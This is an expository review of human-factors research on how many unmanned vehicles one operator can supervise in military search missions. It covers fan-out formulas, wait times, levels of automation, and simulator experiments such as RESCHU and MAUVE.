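# One Operator, Several Unmanned Vehicles: Supervision and Scheduling in Military Search Missions

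## What does one person do when supervising several vehicles in a search?

Unmanned vehicles are aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines that carry no crew. Armed forces use them largely to observe places with cameras and send the pictures back to operators at a control station. Nehme (2009) reported in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that a typical unmanned aircraft in the 2000s needed two operators, one to navigate and one to work the camera, and that ground, surface and undersea vehicles each needed at least one. The US military wanted one operator to supervise several vehicles instead, and it was still pursuing the idea in 2026 with a prize challenge for "orchestrator" software.

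One person cannot supervise several vehicles while piloting them remotely, because a remote pilot steers continuously and can hardly look away. Under supervisory control, the operator sets goals and steps in when needed, while each vehicle steers itself. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes the work as three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop is navigation, which means reaching waypoints on time and avoiding threats and no-fly zones. In the outermost loop, the operator monitors the sensor data and decides what the mission needs next. An outer loop fails if an inner one fails, and an operator who has to fly by hand has little attention left for anything else. All the multi-vehicle studies that Cummings and colleagues compared had therefore automated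 the innermost loop. The outermost loop required judgement and experience, which they thought automation could not in general supply in 2007.

The two people at the controls are a small part of the staff. *The Reaper Harvest* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2011) reports that Philip Breedlove, a US Air Force general, put the number needed for one combat air patrol (the service's unit for one orbit of coverage) at 180 to 200. This includes the people who handle maintenance, launch and recovery, and flying, as well as a large group who turn the video into usable intelligence. Having one operator control several aircraft would reduce some of the flying staff. It would do little to reduce the number of people who watch the video unless the operator also watched it, as most of the experiments assume.

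### One vehicle, then three

RESCHU, a simulator that Nehme and colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presents a simplified version of the job. The operator sees a map showing the vehicles, threat areas and diamonds that mark places of interest. Software sends a vehicle to a diamond, and an alert flashes when it arrives. The operator clicks to open the vehicle's camera window and reads a description of the object to find, such as a car, a swimming pool or a helicopter pad. Operators pan and zoom until they find it, mark it with a right-click, and learn from a message whether the answer was correct. The software then sends the vehicle to another diamond, and the cycle repeats.

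A search task runs from the alert to the answer. In between, the operator can choose to redirect a vehicle to a nearer location or route it around a threat area, because the route planner sometimes produces poor plans, as real planners do. If the operator is busy when an aircraft arrives, the aircraft circles the location until its turn.

With one vehicle, the job is easy. Suppose a search takes 25 seconds, close to the averages in Nehme's experiments, and each flight between locations takes 60 seconds. The operator works for 25 seconds of every 85 and has nothing to search in the remaining minute. In that minute, the operator can do the searches for a second and a third vehicle, provided the vehicles arrive at even intervals.

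Suppose the three vehicles arrive ten seconds apart. The operator opens the first vehicle's images at once, while the second vehicle circles for 15 seconds and the third for 30. The bunching then disappears, because the vehicles leave 25 seconds apart and, if their flights are equally long, return 25 seconds apart. But if the first vehicle's next image is hard and takes a minute, the other two arrive while the operator is still looking at it, and each waits 35 seconds. The operator had enough time for all three on average, but vehicles still had to wait because the timing was uneven, as it always is in real searches.

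The waiting vehicles form a queue, but the operator need not take them in order of arrival. An operator may prefer the vehicle over the most valuable target, or the one whose image looks quick to search. Queueing theorists would call the operator a single server, meaning one who attends to one vehicle at a time. The assumption goes back to psychologists of the 1950s, who argued that a person can solve only one complex problem at a time, and researchers had already used it to model air traffic controllers and pilots scanning their instruments. Other researchers disagree and treat people as parallel processors. Nehme reconciles the two views by arguing that people can do several simple perceptual tasks at once, as drivers do, but take problems that need judgement one by one.

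Searching an image takes both perception, to scan it, and judgement, to decide whether a pale circle on a crowded roof is a helicopter pad. RESCHU has only one camera window, so experiments with it cannot show whether a practised operator could follow two feeds at once. Switching tasks also takes time. Studies that Nehme reviews found a delay even when people switched between simple tasks, and a substantial one when they switched between vehicles.

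### How busy, how aware, how much help

Utilization is the share of mission time in which the operator is busy with a task. In the example above, it is 29 percent with one vehicle and 88 percent with three. In Nehme's experiment, 74 people, ten of whom had worked with unmanned vehicles before, each supervised five simulated vehicles for ten minutes. Those with three aircraft and two undersea vehicles averaged about 64 percent utilization. Those with a more mixed team, which needed attention less often, averaged about 54 percent. Nehme counted only active use of the display, so a participant who was studying the map and worrying about the next arrival counted as idle. Utilization measured this way probably underestimates mental effort.

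Situation awareness is harder to measure. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) uses the psychologist Mica Endsley's standard definition, which is noticing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. In a search mission, the operator has to notice that vehicle 3 is flashing, understand that it has arrived and is waiting, and foresee that vehicle 5 will cross a threat area before the next search is over. A vehicle can circle for a long time even when the operator is free, because the operator has not noticed it. On the map this looks just like queueing, but the remedy is a better alert rather than the faster searching that would shorten a queue.

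The third term, level of automation, describes how much of a decision or action the software takes over from the operator. Cummings and colleagues condense an older ten-step scale into six levels. Applied to one decision, where a vehicle should go next, they look like this:

| Level | Who chooses the next location |
|---|---|
| I | The operator, without help |
| II | The operator, from a full list of possible locations |
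| III | The operator, from a shortlist |
| IV | The software proposes one location and sends the vehicle if the operator agrees ("management by consent") |
| V | The software proposes one location and sends the vehicle unless the operator objects in time ("management by exception") |
| VI | The software alone |

A single system can automate different tasks at different levels. RESCHU flies the vehicles at level VI. It chooses locations at roughly level V, since it assigns them without being asked and lets the operator change them. The search itself is at level I, because the operator gets a picture and a description and has to find the object by eye. The term "highly automated" therefore fits the flying but not the search, which takes up most of the operator's time.

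### Why searching is a special case

Much of the work the software leaves to the operator is quick. In Nehme's experiment, a high-altitude aircraft that gathers information about new locations needed a single click when it arrived, while searching images took about 24 seconds. Adding a vehicle that brings back images to search therefore gives the operator much more work than adding a high-altitude aircraft, so the number of vehicles alone is a poor measure of workload.

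Searches also vary far more than most jobs that people schedule. Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings (2010), in *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling*, contrast factory work, where a planner knows roughly how long a machine needs for each part, with search tasks, which are mainly perceptual and differ greatly from one operator to another. Searches also differ from one image to another. Bertuccelli and Cummings (2012), in *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks*, used satellite and aerial scenes from Google Maps, some easy (a fighter jet in the open) and some deliberately hard (a helicopter pad in a cluttered city). The pace of the mission may matter too. Nehme's participants took 24.4 seconds per search with the busier team and 27.6 with the calmer one, perhaps because they felt free to linger with the calmer team, though Nehme cautions that the experiment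 was not designed to establish the cause.

A search can also end in a wrong answer. An operator may study an image for 40 seconds and still mark the wrong roof, whereas a vehicle that reaches its waypoint has completed that task.

The targets in Bertuccelli and Cummings's experiment did not move, so an aircraft could circle for another half minute and lose only time and fuel. A truck on a road may be gone by then. An operator following moving targets could not let vehicles queue so freely, and the results probably make the arrangement look better than it would be with such targets. The experiment also had a target in every image, whereas real surveillance video is mostly empty. The journalist Noah Shachtman guessed in The Washington Times (2010) that 90 percent of footage is useless, with no way of knowing in advance which 90 percent. Outside the experiment, an operator has to decide when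 to stop looking without knowing whether there is anything to find.

### The flood of images

Supervising several vehicles was already an old ambition by 2010, but a new kind of camera made the searching urgent. Until then a Predator or Reaper, the US Air Force's main unmanned aircraft, had produced one stream of video. Gorgon Stare, a sensor pod that watches a wide area, was to give a single aircraft 10 streams and later as many as 65, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A draft memo by Air Force testers, dated December 2010, recommended against fielding the first version until several faults were fixed, including poor infrared performance. Even so, it was clear that aircraft would be producing more video. David Deptula, a retired general who had run Air Force intelligence, warned in the same magazine article that the service was already "swimming in sensors" and had to take care not to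 drown in what they recorded.

Officials measured the problem by the number of analysts needed. General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that one Predator already needed 19 people to process its video and would need 2,000 with the coming sensors, according to The Washington Times. A senior Air Force officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Focusing ISR* in 2013 said the service had about 6,000 analysts, would need more than 100,000 by around 2015, and would obviously not get them. These extrapolations assume that analysts would keep watching every stream as closely as before. A 2012 RAND study quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward an Unblinking Eye* concluded that this way of working had to change, because treating wide-area imagery like ordinary video would make the growth in staff unsustainable.

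One possible change was to have software examine some of the imagery. An engineer at the Harris Corporation, a defence contractor, told The Washington Times in 2010 that algorithms to extract the relevant content from video would be technically feasible within three years. Three years later, in *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) were investigating the potential of tools that help analysts detect, identify and track objects. Another possible change was to direct the operator's attention better by advising which images to open and in what order. The MIT group took this second approach, and Bertuccelli and colleagues, as well as Bertuccelli and Cummings, cite Gorgon Stare as a reason for their work.

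For the person at the screen, 64 images from one aircraft pose much the same problem as one image from each of 64 aircraft. That is why research on supervising vehicles overlapped with research on coping with imagery in these years. But different people usually did the two jobs. Cartwright's analysts, for example, did not route aircraft, although participants in the MIT experiments did both. The difficulty persisted after the first sensors. Rishi (2024) still describes recognising targets in video as work that needs close scrutiny from an operator and gets harder with greater altitude or more vehicles.

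### Three different questions

The question "How many vehicles can one person handle?" has at least three meanings. One is how many vehicles the operator can keep moving, so that none sits idle for long. Estimates of this number are called fan-out, and Nehme and Cummings point out that the usual formulas for it are not linked to how well the mission goes.

It can also mean how many images the operator can examine, and extra vehicles soon stop increasing that number. If each search takes 25 seconds, the operator can complete at most 48 in a 20-minute mission, however many aircraft supply the images.

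It can also mean how many targets the operator finds, which is presumably what a commander cares about. This depends on how many images the operator examines and how often the answers are right.

Bertuccelli and Cummings had 36 people each supervise six simulated aircraft in 20-minute sessions, with a new target appearing every 30 seconds on average, or about 40 per session. When participants had to give an answer on each image before moving on, they were right 73 percent of the time but found only about 55 percent of all the targets. These averages imply that a participant gave an answer on roughly 30 of the 40 targets, got 22 right, and never dealt with the other ten. By the paper's measure, participants were busy only 43 percent of the time, so some targets were probably lost before any searching began, while aircraft were still on their way. The paper notes that the share of targets found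 depends strongly on how the operator routes the vehicles.

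## How is the number of vehicles one person can handle calculated?

A simple formula gives the fan-out, the number of vehicles that one operator can keep going. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed it for ground robots. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used the same ideas to work out how an operator's free time could support a team of robots. Researchers on unmanned aircraft soon adopted the formula, and it is still in use. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a system for commanding military robot swarms, presents it as a useful measure of how many robots one person can run.

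### The original formula

The formula uses two times. One is neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Olsen and Goodrich illustrate it with a robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets an obstacle. If performance means speed towards the goal, neglect time ends when the robot hits a tree, so neglect time is shorter in a denser wood.

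Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring a vehicle back to acceptable performance. It includes choosing the vehicle, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do and turning that decision into a command. Moving the mouse takes up the smallest part of this time.

A vehicle alternates between the two. If neglect time is 300 seconds and interaction time is 60, one cycle lasts 360 seconds and the vehicle takes up a sixth of the operator's time. Six such vehicles would take up all of it. Fan-out is therefore the length of the cycle divided by the interaction time, which simplifies to:

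fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Nehme and Cummings explain the same result with a timeline. While the first vehicle runs unattended for 300 seconds, the operator has time for a 60-second interaction with each of five other vehicles. The "+1" in the formula counts the first vehicle. For the earlier example of 25-second searches and 60-second flights, the formula gives 3.4, so a fourth vehicle would need more time than the operator has.

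The calculation is simple because it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the vehicles are identical, so one pair of times describes them all. It also assumes that they are independent, so no vehicle has to wait for another to finish its part of a job and no single command serves two of them. Finally, it assumes that the operator never causes a delay. Requests for help must arrive one after another, and the operator must notice each one immediately and always turn to the vehicle that needs it. Nehme and Cummings list these last conditions and conclude that they cannot hold in practice.

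Olsen and Goodrich knew that a designer could raise fan-out without improving anything. A slower robot takes longer to reach the tree, which raises its neglect time and its fan-out, although it covers less ground. Neglect time and interaction time also affect each other. A robot that accepted instructions in formal logic might run unattended for hours, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator would gain nothing.

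### Measuring fan-out with real people

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the formula on people who steered simulated robots through mazes. Groups of eight raced each other for cash prizes, because earlier volunteers working alone for a fixed payment often made little effort. Each person had to reach ten targets hidden in unexplored parts of the maze and had 18 robots, deliberately more than anyone could use. The researchers took the average number of robots moving as the fan-out that people actually achieved.

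| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles but gets stuck in dead ends | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around the obstacles it can sense | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Better automation raised the number, as the formula implies, but so did an easier maze. With the same software and display, people ran nearly twice as many of the robots that could plan when there were fewer obstacles. A fan-out figure therefore applies only to a particular combination of vehicle, display and task.

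Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first put each robot at a random place in the maze, gave it a random goal and timed how long it kept going with no user present. The results were consistently too high because users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots before they got stuck. Users also set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones. Olsen and Wood instead timed how long robots actually worked between commands, which they called activity time, and divided that by interaction time.

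They checked the formula indirectly, because nobody can see when a user is thinking about a particular robot. They divided activity time by the measured fan-out to get the implied effort per interaction, and expected this to be the same for all three robots because the display was the same. In the first set of races, the values matched within the margin of error. On a smaller screen, where users had to scroll, the implied effort was clearly higher for the simplest robot than for the other two.

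In a further test, as the bouncing robots got faster, the number that people kept active fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the effort per interaction fell by more than a quarter. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that a person with fewer active robots spends less time choosing between them and remembering what each was doing. If that is right, an interaction time measured with one vehicle is too short for six, and the formula will overestimate how many vehicles an operator can handle, even if they never delay.

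### Three kinds of waiting

A larger problem arises when two vehicles need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that vehicles lose time in three ways that the original formula ignores.

Suppose two aircraft need new routes at nearly the same moment. The operator spends 40 seconds working out where the first should go, and it continues on its bad route in the meantime. Cummings and Mitchell call this delay wait time during the interaction. The second aircraft waits the same 40 seconds before the operator looks at it, which is wait time in the queue. Meanwhile, a third aircraft is drifting towards a threat area and the operator has not noticed. This is wait time through lost situation awareness, and it can last from seconds to minutes.

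The first kind is already part of the interaction time, so the revised formula adds only the other two:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

With 300 seconds of neglect time and 60 seconds of interaction time, the original formula gives six vehicles. If each vehicle also waits 60 seconds per cycle, the estimate drops to 300 ÷ 120 + 1, or 3.5.

The original formula is based on how much of the operator's time each vehicle takes, but an aircraft that circles unattended for a minute takes none of that time. If only the operator's time counted, the delay would even allow a seventh vehicle, because each one would now need 60 seconds out of every 420 instead of every 360. The revised formula measures the share of time a vehicle spends below acceptable performance. In the example, this is 120 of every 420 seconds, and 420 divided by 120 is 3.5. Cummings and Mitchell justify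 counting the delay by saying that the operator should have spent that time on the interaction.

Waiting also increases with the number of vehicles, because queues get longer. If a researcher measured the 60 seconds with six vehicles, an operator with three would probably see shorter queues, and the true limit would be somewhat above 3.5. The estimate is most reliable when the researcher measures waiting with about as many vehicles as the formula gives.

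### The MAUVE experiment

Cummings and Mitchell built a simulator called MAUVE (Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment) to find out how long vehicles actually wait. The operator supervised four identical aircraft on a strike mission against enemy air defences, using one screen with a map and another with a schedule. Each aircraft started with a planned route and a list of targets, and had to hit each target within a set time window.

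The operator watched the aircraft's progress and changed the plan when something unexpected happened, such as a new threat area or a system failure that forced an aircraft to return home. In three of the four versions of the software, the operator also armed and fired the weapons. Nobody had to search images, so the interactions were mostly replanning, and the times do not apply directly to a search mission.

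Operators could also ask for a later deadline at a target. The simulator almost always granted a request made 15 minutes ahead and never granted one made at the last moment.

Twelve people took part, ten men and two women, aged 20 to 42. Nine were active-duty officers or members of an officer training programme, and nine had some experience as pilots, but none had operated unmanned aircraft in service. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven replanning events and one with 13. In the busier session some events came in groups of two or three within a minute. Each participant used one of four versions of the schedule display, so there were three people per version:

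| Version | What the software did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed targets, deadlines and the next expected action in a table |
| Passive | Drew the same information as a timeline for each aircraft |
| Active | Added warnings of periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and proposed changes to the schedule |
| Superactive | Drew the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

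Vehicles waited an average of 81.5 seconds during the interaction and 35.0 seconds in the queue. Waits caused by problems the operator had not noticed averaged 263.7 seconds, more than twice the other two combined. They made up 63 percent of all waiting in the session with seven events and 72 percent in the session with 13. The waits varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 240 seconds for those caused by unnoticed problems.

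Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed when an aircraft needed help and the participant was doing nothing. Typically the participant had forgotten to fire on a target and left the aircraft circling, or had let an aircraft fly into a threat area without trying to turn it. Most of the waiting therefore happened while the participant was free to help.

The measure is rough, though, because participants who had seen the problem and were thinking about it without touching the mouse also counted as unaware. Some of the 263.7 seconds was probably thinking time.

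The original formula did not include waiting time. When Cummings and Mitchell used the waiting times from the busier session in the revised formula, the estimated number of vehicles one person could handle fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software version.

### Why the advice made things worse

The active version was meant to help operators see busy periods coming and spread out the work. Cummings and Mitchell had expected operators using it to be among the quickest to notice problems, because it kept them involved. In the busier session, however, these operators left problems unnoticed for significantly longer than those with the superactive version, and their aircraft also waited longer in the queue. By the revised estimate, they were not effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had.

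The cause was that operators with no specific task fixated on removing the predicted busy periods, usually by asking for later deadlines. The software handled one conflict at a time, so accepting its proposal could create a new conflict later in the schedule, which the operator would then try to resolve. Meanwhile, an aircraft that needed immediate help got none. Most of the queueing built up late in the session, when several difficult replanning events occurred together.

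In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a companion paper on the same 12 people, Cummings and Mitchell add a second cause. The display highlighted busy periods five minutes away and 15 minutes away in the same way, although the near ones were very likely to happen and the distant ones much less so. People allowed for this difference under low workload, but under stress they treated all the warnings as equally certain.

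The companion paper also reports mission scores, which combined targets destroyed, damage assessments completed, and penalties for errors such as firing on the wrong target. With 13 events, operators using the active version scored significantly lower than those using the other three, whose scores did not differ from one another. With seven events, scores did not differ between any of the versions. So overloaded operators did better with a plain table than with a timeline that gave advice. The later experiments on timeline advice bear on whether a better design would have avoided this.

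### Why capacity still fell when the software acted alone

The superactive version left the operator with the least to do, and its estimate fell the least, though still by 36 percent. The software handled arming and firing, the most predictable part of the job, but the operator had to get each aircraft to the right target on time and deal with anything unexpected. Firing on schedule did not help an operator who had not noticed a new threat area or a changed order.

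The veto had the same weakness, because the operator had to know that there was something to stop. For 30 seconds before each action, a coloured box appeared beside the timeline, and the operator could use it to stop the software. During each session, chat messages cancelled some targets. Across all versions, participants wrongly destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busier session and one in the calmer session.

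These errors were more common with the manual and superactive versions than with the other two, though the difference was not statistically significant. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) made a stronger claim in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, the original technical report on the experiment. They wrote that the highest level of automation did best on several measures but led to more cases of an aircraft destroying a friendly target.

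Participants with the superactive version did best on the chat questions that tested whether they understood the current situation, probably because they had more time to watch. They were no better than the others at predicting what would happen next. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that these participants trusted the software and did not check its actions against the latest orders. The evidence is thin because there were few errors, but this would explain how people with more time to watch could still allow the wrong weapon to be released.

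### Can the vehicle wait, or must the operator be ready?

Fan-out models fall into two families. In one, a vehicle that needs attention can wait until the operator is free. In the other, the operator must always be available, because a vehicle that has to wait may crash or miss its only chance.

Whether vehicles can wait for attention makes a large difference to how many one operator can handle, even when the vehicles are identical. Suppose again that each vehicle needs 60 seconds of attention in every 360, and that these needs arise at random and independently. When one vehicle needs attention, the chance that at least one other already does is 17 percent with two vehicles, 31 percent with three, and 60 percent with six. An operator who can never keep a vehicle waiting therefore can't handle even two, unless someone staggers their demands. The operator can handle more if all the vehicles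 can wait, and how many more depends on how much delay the mission can tolerate.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots to handle objects, covers an easier case than vehicles because its robots can wait safely. In one task, which involved a test tube, a person had to step in for 42 seconds for every 1,365 seconds of robot work. Ten such robots would keep one person busy about 31 percent of the time, and the original formula would allow more than 30. The paper points out that averages like these do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot may have to wait. It proposes pausing only the robot that needs help while the others continue, but it did not test this with ten robots. An aircraft cannot pause this way and can at best circle while it waits.

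In a search mission, an aircraft can belong to both families. It can wait over a stationary target, but it needs attention immediately if its route crosses a threat area or the target may move. MAUVE also mixed the two, because an aircraft could circle near a target but would miss it if the time window closed.

When vehicles can wait, the operator can also choose which one to help first. *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* compared ways of making this choice in simulations of robots surveying an area. The robots covered the area much faster when priority went to tasks that would get them running on their own again sooner, rather than to tasks that arrived first. The schedule also changed the largest number of robots one person could manage, although neither fan-out formula has a term for scheduling.

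### How far to trust the estimates

Only three people tested each version in MAUVE, so one unusually forgetful participant could have shifted any of the averages. Cummings and Mitchell say that the small numbers limit how far the results generalise. The evidence for the effect of workload is stronger, because all 12 people did both sessions and waiting for unnoticed problems rose clearly from the calmer session to the busier one. It is safer to conclude that unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting than to rely on the exact drop of 36 or 67 percent.

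Cummings and Mitchell say the revised formula is meant to set an upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control, given what people and machines can do, not to predict the exact number. The original formula is even more optimistic, because an operator at its limit would be busy every second of the mission, and studies they cite found that performance suffers when operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time. Both formulas also give one number for a whole mission, although workload rises and falls. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) therefore adapts fan-out into a model that predicts workload as it changes.

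Recent experiments confirm that the older estimates run high. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson, Goodrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work unaided with how long the operator thinks it can. The first sets the potential fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below it as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. This fits Olsen and Wood's observation 20 years earlier that users who did not trust their robots interrupted them too soon.

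The researchers tested the idea with a simulated escape room, described in *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025). Players send robots to fetch keys and open locks before time runs out. Each time they deal with a robot, they estimate how long it will work alone, and the simulator records how many robots are active each second. The two most common older models both predicted more active robots than people achieved, and the new model came closer. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) found the same in a second, less predictable setting. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) extends the model to commands that go to a whole group, which the older formulas cannot handle. All of this work used simulated robots and fairly simple tasks, so it is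 better evidence that the older formulas overestimate how many robots a person can handle than it is of how many aircraft a military operator could supervise.

The formulas do not measure mission success, so an operator could control the predicted number of aircraft and still hit the wrong targets. The largest team an operator can keep going also does not necessarily achieve the most. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo simulated an operator who could use spare time to attend to robots before their performance fell to the minimum. Total performance was highest when the operator ran about half the maximum number of robots. The exact share depends on the simulation's assumptions, as they acknowledge, but it is plausible that performance improved because vehicles do better when they get help early instead of only when they must have it.

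Nehme and Cummings describe an alternative based on the mission, which chooses the team size that minimizes the combined cost of missed targets and operating the aircraft. Adding aircraft to a small team reduces the number of missed targets, but a team that is too large includes aircraft that add operating costs and that the operator cannot use well. To apply this method, a planner has to know how the number of targets found changes with each added vehicle, which fan-out formulas do not show.

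## What happens to search results as vehicles are added?

Experimenters can measure the effect of adding vehicles directly by giving people teams of different sizes and counting what they find. In the experiments below, most of them with simulated ground robots, results improved up to about six or eight robots per person and then levelled off or fell.

Reading such results requires some care, because the total and the result per vehicle behave differently. Suppose one operator runs the same mission with four team sizes:

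| Vehicles | Targets found | Targets per vehicle | Gained from the last two vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.0 | |
| 4 | 12 | 3.0 | 4 |
| 6 | 14 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 8 | 14 | 1.8 | 0 |

The number of targets found per vehicle falls with each added vehicle, but the operator still finds almost twice as many targets with six vehicles as with two. This drop does not show that the operator is overloaded. The vehicles may be running out of easy targets or searching ground that another vehicle has already covered. Overload is a more likely explanation when the total stops rising while plenty of targets remain, and more likely still when the total falls. A commander who has to pay for the vehicles would stop adding them before the total stops rising. If two more vehicles cost as much as three targets are worth, the best team in this example has four vehicles.

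### Steering or looking?

Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, had people search a simulated building for disaster victims with 4, 8 and 12 wheeled robots. They split up the job to find out which part first demands more attention than the operator has. Lewis and Sycara report in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams* that the study had 45 paid participants, 15 in each of three versions of the job, and that each worked with all three team sizes.

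In the full version, operators gave each robot a series of waypoints to drive to. They watched small video feeds from all the robots and could enlarge one to pan and tilt its camera. When they saw a victim, they stopped the robot, worked out its position and heading, and marked the victim on a map built from the robots' laser scans. A mark within two metres of the victim counted as a find.

A second group only explored, covering as much of the building as possible. A third group only looked for victims, while the robots followed set paths. For those paths, the researchers replayed a typical run from the exploring group and let participants pause a robot to mark a victim. Paths recorded from the full job would have shown where the victims were, because operators had paused robots beside them. A software planner would have driven without pausing and probably covered more ground.

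People doing the full job found more victims with eight robots than with four, but fewer with 12 than with eight. Their workload rose with each increase in team size. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010) add in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, which appears to describe the same experiment, that people doing the full job with 12 robots found only half as many victims as people who only looked for them. Those who only looked also reported a lower workload and marked victims more accurately.

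Steering seems to have been the limiting task. People who only explored covered about as much ground as people who also searched for victims, so dropping the search did not help them drive more robots. But dropping the steering doubled the number of victims found with 12 robots. *Using Humans as Sensors in Robotic Search* (Lewis, Wang and colleagues, 2009) also concludes that adding robots overloaded people who had to navigate and had much less effect on people who only looked for victims.

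The data are also consistent with a slightly different explanation, that participants put driving first and looked at the video with whatever attention was left. Looking would then have suffered because it was a lower priority, not because it needed little attention. Automating the steering is the obvious remedy in either case.

Lewis and Sycara compare the looking-only job to that of an unmanned aircraft's camera operator, who can move the camera but not the aircraft. Supervising aircraft that fly themselves is closer to this than to the full job, so the peak at eight robots does not apply. But marking became less accurate as the number of robots grew, even for people who had no steering to do.

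With live video, a victim can also pass one camera while the operator is watching another. In *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search*, Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues (2009) tried to solve this by storing panoramic pictures that operators could search when they had time. They thought this might help most with larger teams. However, with 4, 8 and 12 robots, people found about as many victims with stored pictures as with live video, and located them less accurately. This result is consistent with steering being the bottleneck, since operators with stored pictures still had to steer the robots.

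The accuracy of the marks affects the count of victims found. In an earlier comparison of the two displays with four robots, which Lewis and Sycara also describe, people found an average of 4.5 victims when a mark within two metres of the victim counted and 2.7 when it had to be within 75 centimetres.

### Handing the steering to software

The same researchers, Wang, Lewis and Chien, then tested automated steering in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*. They had 30 pairs of people search for victims for 25 minutes, each pair sharing 24 robots. Participants in 15 pairs set the waypoints themselves, while in the other 15 the robots planned their own routes and participants took over only when a robot got stuck.

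Pairs with self-steering robots found 15.9 victims on average, against 12.3 for pairs who steered by hand, and their robots covered about 730 square metres against 639. The pairs who steered by hand gave about eight of their robots only one set of waypoints and gave another four none. Half their robots therefore did little or nothing, and each person regularly used about six.

Wang, Lewis and Chien attribute the whole gain in victims found to the larger area searched, because both groups found about 0.02 victims per square metre. Lewis and Sycara report on all 60 pairs in the wider study, including pairs who divided the robots between them. In their results, automation also increased the number of victims found, but there was no significant difference in area searched. The evidence for the gain is therefore stronger than the evidence that a larger area explains it.

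Automation also slowed the marking of victims. After selecting a robot, people needed 31 seconds to mark a victim when software steered and 19 seconds when they had steered themselves. Those who had planned the routes already knew roughly where each robot was and which way it was facing, while the others had to work it out. Victims also passed out of view unmarked more often with self-steering robots, 70 times per session against 43, though the robots' almost constant movement probably brought more victims past the cameras. Lewis, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Process and performance in human-robot teams*, take such measures as a sign that automated steering may weaken situation awareness. However, the average error in the marks' positions was about a fifth smaller with automation, which suggests the opposite. Lewis and Sycara suggest that people with less to do could take more care over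 each mark.

### Why added robots stop helping

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) increased team size in smaller steps and looked more closely at what goes wrong. Twelve people, ten of them students, each supervised teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. The robots had to bring objects out of a maze before it "blew up" along with anything still inside.

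The operator gave a robot a destination, and the robot found its own way there through the partly unknown maze. When it reached an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for searching a camera image. The operator then sent the robot to an exit. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) explain that the experiment was meant to resemble missions such as gathering intelligence over a city before daylight, in which someone assigns aircraft to places, reroutes them and examines their images. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

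Participants collected more objects with each increase in team size up to six robots, after which the number of objects levelled off. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they fetched more of the objects deep in the maze. The larger teams also lost significantly more robots than teams of two or four. Participants scored best with four to six robots.

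To explain this, Crandall and Cummings divided the work into three parts and measured each:

- Interaction efficiency is how well the operator's attention helps a robot. They measured it by interaction time, which hardly changed. It was 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two.
- Neglect efficiency is how well a robot does when left alone. They measured it by neglect time, which rose steeply with team size.
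- Attention allocation efficiency is how well the operator chooses which robot to help next. They estimated it by simulating near-optimal choices and counting how often the operator made the same ones. The match got worse as the team grew.

Neglect time rose as robots were added, even though the robots had the same software in every session. With two robots, people had time to spare and kept correcting routes that looked wrong, which cut the neglect periods short. With eight, they left the robots alone and sent them on longer trips. Neglect time therefore depends partly on how busy the operator is, so it is an unreliable basis for fan-out formulas. The original formula gave higher estimates when the times came from sessions with more robots. The version with waiting time was more consistent, but its estimates were below the four to six robots that worked best.

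So people dealt with each robot about as quickly in large teams as in small ones, but they more often dealt with the wrong one. This fits the MAUVE experiment, in which vehicles waited mostly because the operator had not noticed they needed help.

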